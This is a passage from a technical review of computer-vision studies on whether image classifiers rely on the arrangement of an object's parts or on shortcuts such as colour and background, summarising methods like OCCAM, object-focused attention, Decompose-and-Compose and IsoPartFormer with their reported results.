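One way to teach a network to use the arrangement of parts is to train it on classes that share all their parts. *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2025) did this with handwritten letters. Each picture was a grid of 25 cells, four of which held a letter. In the configural task, all 24 classes contained L, R, N and M and differed only in where the letters were, so a network could not tell them apart by counting letters. These classes serve as counterexamples for each other, much as bicycles with scattered parts would if a training set contained them. In the local task, the positions stayed the same and the letters differed.

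The researchers tested networks on classes that were not in the training set. Each network had to match a rotated or shrunken picture to one of four examples, each from a different new class. After training on only four classes, the networks did rather poorly on the configural task. With more classes they quickly approached their best accuracy, although the total number of training pictures stayed the same, so the improvement came from the greater variety of arrangements. Replacing the letters with unfamiliar ones barely affected accuracy on the configural task but lowered it considerably on the local task.

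Jang and colleagues also trained networks on patterns in which letters and their positions both identified the class. When tested with only one cue, the networks did much better with positions than with letters. In contrast, the networks trained on digits and trucks in section 5 used the simpler cue. Jang and colleagues suggest that arrangement is more useful because it survives rotation and scaling better than local detail. Arrangement may also have been the easier cue here, since handwriting varies and the positions were fixed. Shifting the letters reduced the networks' reliance on arrangement only a little.

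The results also held for faces. Networks trained on rotated and rescaled photographs of faces were better at telling apart computer-drawn faces that differed in the spacing of their features than ones that differed in the features themselves. Networks trained on ImageNet showed no such advantage. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) also found that two face-trained networks detected changes to both features and spacing. Nearly every face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so the presence of these parts can't identify anyone, whereas few ImageNet classes differ only in how the same parts fit together.

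Architecture mattered less than one might expect. Recurrent networks had no noticeable advantage over feedforward ones, although a pre-trained ViT favoured the arrangement of parts more than a pre-trained ResNet-50 did.

These experiments show that training on suitable counterexamples can make a network sensitive to how parts are arranged. They didn't test whether a network would reject a part shown on its own, because every picture had four letters and belonged to some class. A network might also have told the four candidates apart by the positions of two letters, without using the other two.

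The idea is harder to apply to photographs. A network trained on cat pictures whose pieces have been shuffled, labeled "no cat", could learn to detect the straight cuts between the pieces. The letter patterns avoid this problem because no arrangement has visible cuts.

### When colour is enough

In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) studied why networks ignore shape when another feature also predicts the label. In one dataset, the first class was wide rectangles in red or blue, and the second was tall rectangles in green or magenta. Other datasets used stripes instead of colours, or L and T shapes instead of rectangles.

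VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers learned the training pictures almost perfectly, but scored about 50% (chance) on grey shapes and close to 0% when the colours or stripes contradicted the shapes. When only shape was available in training, VGG-19 reached 98.2% on the rectangles and 84% on the letters. ResNet-50 reached 75.5% on the rectangles and failed to learn the letters. The transformers learned both tasks only after pre-training on ImageNet.

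Their explanation is that training averages the weight changes from many pictures, which favours colour over shape. A filter that responds weakly to red receives much the same change from every red rectangle, so the changes add up. A filter for vertical edges responds to nearly every rectangle, but its changes also depend on the rectangle's colour and the shade of grey behind it, so many of them cancel out. The network therefore learns colour faster at first, and gradient starvation (section 5) could then slow the learning of shape further.

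To test this, Jarvers and Neumann grouped pictures that would change a network's weights in similar ways. The groups matched the classes well for a network that used colour, but poorly for one that used shape.

They also built a small CNN in which neighbouring positions in a feature map compete, which suppresses activity in uniform areas. After training with both cues, it scored 86.5% on grey rectangles when the other cue had been colour and 82.5% when it had been stripes. On the letters it scored 63.9% and 59.2%, respectively. No other network in this experiment exceeded 60% on any of these tests.

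This is a rare case of a change in architecture reducing a shortcut without any counterexamples. But as Jarvers and Neumann point out, telling wide shapes from tall ones doesn't require a network to detect how several parts fit together, and local corners are enough to tell an L from a T. The ordinary CNNs could also learn shape. Similarly, Doshi (2025) reports that CNNs trained to recognise objects don't link aligned edges into long contours as people do, but fine-tuning can teach them to.

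### Cutting out the object

If the background misleads a classifier, one can remove it before classification. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, did this with a segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions that each cover one object or the background. Their method, OCCAM, crops each region, places it on plain grey and passes it to CLIP. It then has to select the region that contains the object of interest.

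The table gives results for one version of CLIP. The figures for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of images of cars in misleading surroundings, are accuracies on the worst group.

| Test | Whole picture | Region chosen without the label | Region chosen using the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
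| ImageNet-D, background set | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The last column uses the region that gives the correct label the highest probability. This requires knowing the correct label, so the result couldn't be obtained in practice, and it benefits whenever any region happens to lead to the right answer. Rubinstein and colleagues include it to separate the quality of the cut-outs from the problem of choosing between them. The second-to-last column uses the region with the lowest average uncertainty across five CLIP models, which gives a large gain on ImageNet-D, a small one on Waterbirds and a loss on ImageNet-9.

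OCCAM needs no group labels and no further training of the classifier, but its segmentation model learned from about 151,000 pictures with masks.

The cut-outs also help measure how much of the error is due to the background. On CounterAnimals, CLIP was 15 percentage points more accurate on animals in common places than on animals in uncommon ones. The gap was still 8.5 points when the true label was used to choose the region and everything else was replaced with grey. Many of the animals in uncommon places must therefore be harder to recognise for other reasons, so such comparisons overstate the effect of the background.

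Removing the background doesn't make a classifier require every part. If the ears from section 1 lie on a bare windowsill, the segmentation model can separate them from the background, and CLIP may still label them "cat". Replacing the background with grey also removes evidence of whether the rest of the cat is hidden or absent.

OCCAM should be more useful when the whole object is missing, since no region contains it. Rubinstein and colleagues tested something close to this on ImageNet. The five models were more confident on a random object region than on a random background region about 90% of the time. The test didn't measure how often the models predict an object that isn't there.

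### Directing attention during training

Object-focused attention, the method of Trivedy and colleagues, uses masks only during training. For each patch on an object, it encourages a ViT to spread its attention evenly over all patches of the same kind of object. If a dog covers 50 of 256 patches, the target weight is 1/50 for each of those 50 and zero for the others. The training loss is

total loss = classification loss + *α*‖*S* − *B*‖₂,

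where *S* contains the network's attention weights for object patches, *B* contains the targets and *α* is usually 0.7. The extra term disappears after training, so classifying a new picture needs no mask and no additional computation.

To test object-focused attention, Trivedy and colleagues had an image generator replace the backgrounds of 5,000 photographs with oceans, deserts, forests, meadows and beaches. They measured mean average precision, which reflects how well a network ranks pictures containing an object above pictures without it. For a basic ViT, the new backgrounds lowered this score by 7.0 points with ordinary training and by 2.2 points with object-focused attention. After pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k, the drops were 9.3 and 2.2 points.

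Trivedy and colleagues also cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. The ordinary ViT's average precision hardly changed, while that of the version with object-focused attention fell substantially. They take this as evidence that their network represents the whole shape of an object. It is some evidence that the network is more sensitive to how the parts are arranged, but average precision is a poor measure of whether a network rejects a jumbled object. If a network lowered the "dog" logit equally for every shuffled picture, the ones with dogs would still rank highest and its average precision wouldn't change.

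The loss doesn't penalise missing parts either. If only a dog's ears are visible, the target simply spreads their attention over the ears.

### Recombining training pictures

*Decompose-and-Compose* (HosseiniNoohdani, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2024) makes new counterexamples from existing pictures, without hand-drawn masks. The method starts with an ordinary trained network and calculates how much each pixel contributes to the network's answer. It then hides more and more of the least important pixels until the loss starts to rise sharply. The remaining pixels are roughly the smallest region the network needs.

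The method takes the important region of one picture and combines it with the unimportant region of a picture from another class. If *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ are masks that equal 1 in the important regions of pictures *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, the new picture is

*m*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)(1 − *m*ⱼ)*x*ⱼ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)*m*ⱼ*b*,

where *b* is the average colour, which fills the gaps. The new picture keeps the label of *x*ᵢ. Training on such pictures adjusts only the network's last layer.

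The region a network relies on most can be either the object or a misleading cue. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network relied more on the birds than on the background, but on pictures combining digits with photographs, it relied more on the digits, which were the misleading cue. The researchers therefore try both assumptions and keep the one that works better on a validation set.

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, compare this with their method. They cut out each object automatically, generate four new backgrounds for it and train the network to represent these versions similarly. They then train it with extra weight on the groups on which it performs worst. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

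| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | Validation only | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Yadav and colleagues | Training and validation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

Both methods improve greatly on ERM. The differences between them are small compared with the variation between runs, except perhaps on MetaShift.

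Decompose-and-Compose could make part-only responses more common. If a network recognises a gull by its beak, the important region may contain little else. The new picture could then show a gull's beak with much of a sparrow's body, and training would reward the network for answering "waterbird". Yadav and colleagues' method avoids this problem by keeping the whole visible object, but it doesn't teach the network to reject a beak on its own.

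### Birds made of separate parts

Some classifiers show how much each part of an object contributed to their answer. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, show that these explanations can be misleading in transformers, because attention mixes information from the whole picture into every patch. When they processed each part without the others, the accuracy of five such classifiers on 200 bird species fell by between 33 and 82 percentage points, because much of the evidence credited to a part such as a wing had come from elsewhere.

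Their alternative, IsoPartFormer, finds up to six parts without part labels and processes each one separately. It compares every part with a learned prototype for each species. Leaving out the terms for pairs of parts, the logit for species *c* is

Σₖ *s* *w*ₖ(cos(*f*ₖ, *P*_ck) − 1),

where *f*ₖ is the list of numbers for part *k*, *P*_ck is the prototype, *w*ₖ is the part's share of the bird's area and *s* is a positive constant. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match. The full network classified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for a version with full attention.

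Tomczyk and colleagues then replaced one part of a correctly classified bird with the same part from the species the network considered second most likely. They swapped patches inside the network, without editing the photograph, and left out the pair terms. In 1,040 edits, the prediction changed to the donor's species 17.2% of the time with separate parts and 5.7% with full attention. The new part itself still favoured the original species in 3.1% of edits with separate parts, but in 86.3% with full attention, because full attention mixed information from the rest of the bird into the part's features.

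A bird with another species' wing belongs to neither species, so neither rate is simply better. But a single part can change the answer more easily when the network processes parts separately. Separate processing also makes the explanation reliable. Replacing a single term in the sum correctly predicted the new answer in every edit when parts were processed separately, compared with 84.4% of edits under full attention.

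Arrangement is hard to fit into such an explanation because it isn't a property of any one part. To make the score for a wing depend only on the wing, the network has to ignore where the head is. A term for the wing and head together could include their relative position, but IsoPartFormer moves each part to the centre of its own grid before processing it, even for the pair terms. If it finds the same parts in a jumbled bird as in an intact one, it should give both the same logits, much as BagNet does with patches.

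Two of the team's experiments fit this reading. In one, the team blanked out every part but kept its outline and position. The version with separate parts then identified 0.7% of the birds, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while the version with full attention identified 37.5%. In the other, the team stopped the two parts in each pair from exchanging information, and accuracy stayed at 91.8%. The pair terms help a little, apparently by matching the combined appearance of two parts rather than checking how they fit together.

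The formula also does little to penalise missing parts. Each term is at most zero, so it can only penalise a poor match. Suppose *s* is 10 and every part has a cosine of 0.8. A complete bird then scores 10 × (0.8 − 1) = −2. If only the head is visible, the head's share of the area becomes 1, and the score is still −2. The pair terms can only lower the complete bird's logit further. In a small test on 60 birds, removing one part changed the prediction only 2% of the time.

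Separating the parts also doesn't fully remove the influence of the background, because the program that finds the bird still uses the whole picture. When the researchers replaced the background and ran the whole system again, the prediction changed for 21.5% of birds, compared with 18.5% for the version with full attention.

### What the tests covered

The letter patterns and shuffled grids directly tested sensitivity to arrangement. The comparison between Decompose-and-Compose and Yadav and colleagues' method includes only worst-group and average accuracy, which can't show whether a network relies on a single part (section 6).

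| Method | Extra labels or masks | Tests relevant to parts or absence |
|---|---|---|
| Letter patterns | Classes with shared parts | Same letters rearranged |
| Competition between positions | None | Grey shapes, but no rearranged parts |
| OCCAM | A segmentation model | Confidence on background regions |
| Object-focused attention | Object masks in training | Shuffled pieces |
| Decompose-and-Compose | Group labels for validation | Worst-group and average accuracy only |
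| Yadav and colleagues | Group labels and automatic masks | Worst-group and average accuracy only |
| IsoPartFormer | No part labels | Parts swapped, removed or blanked out, but not moved |

None of the tests in the table shows a loose part in a photograph and counts "no object" as the right answer.
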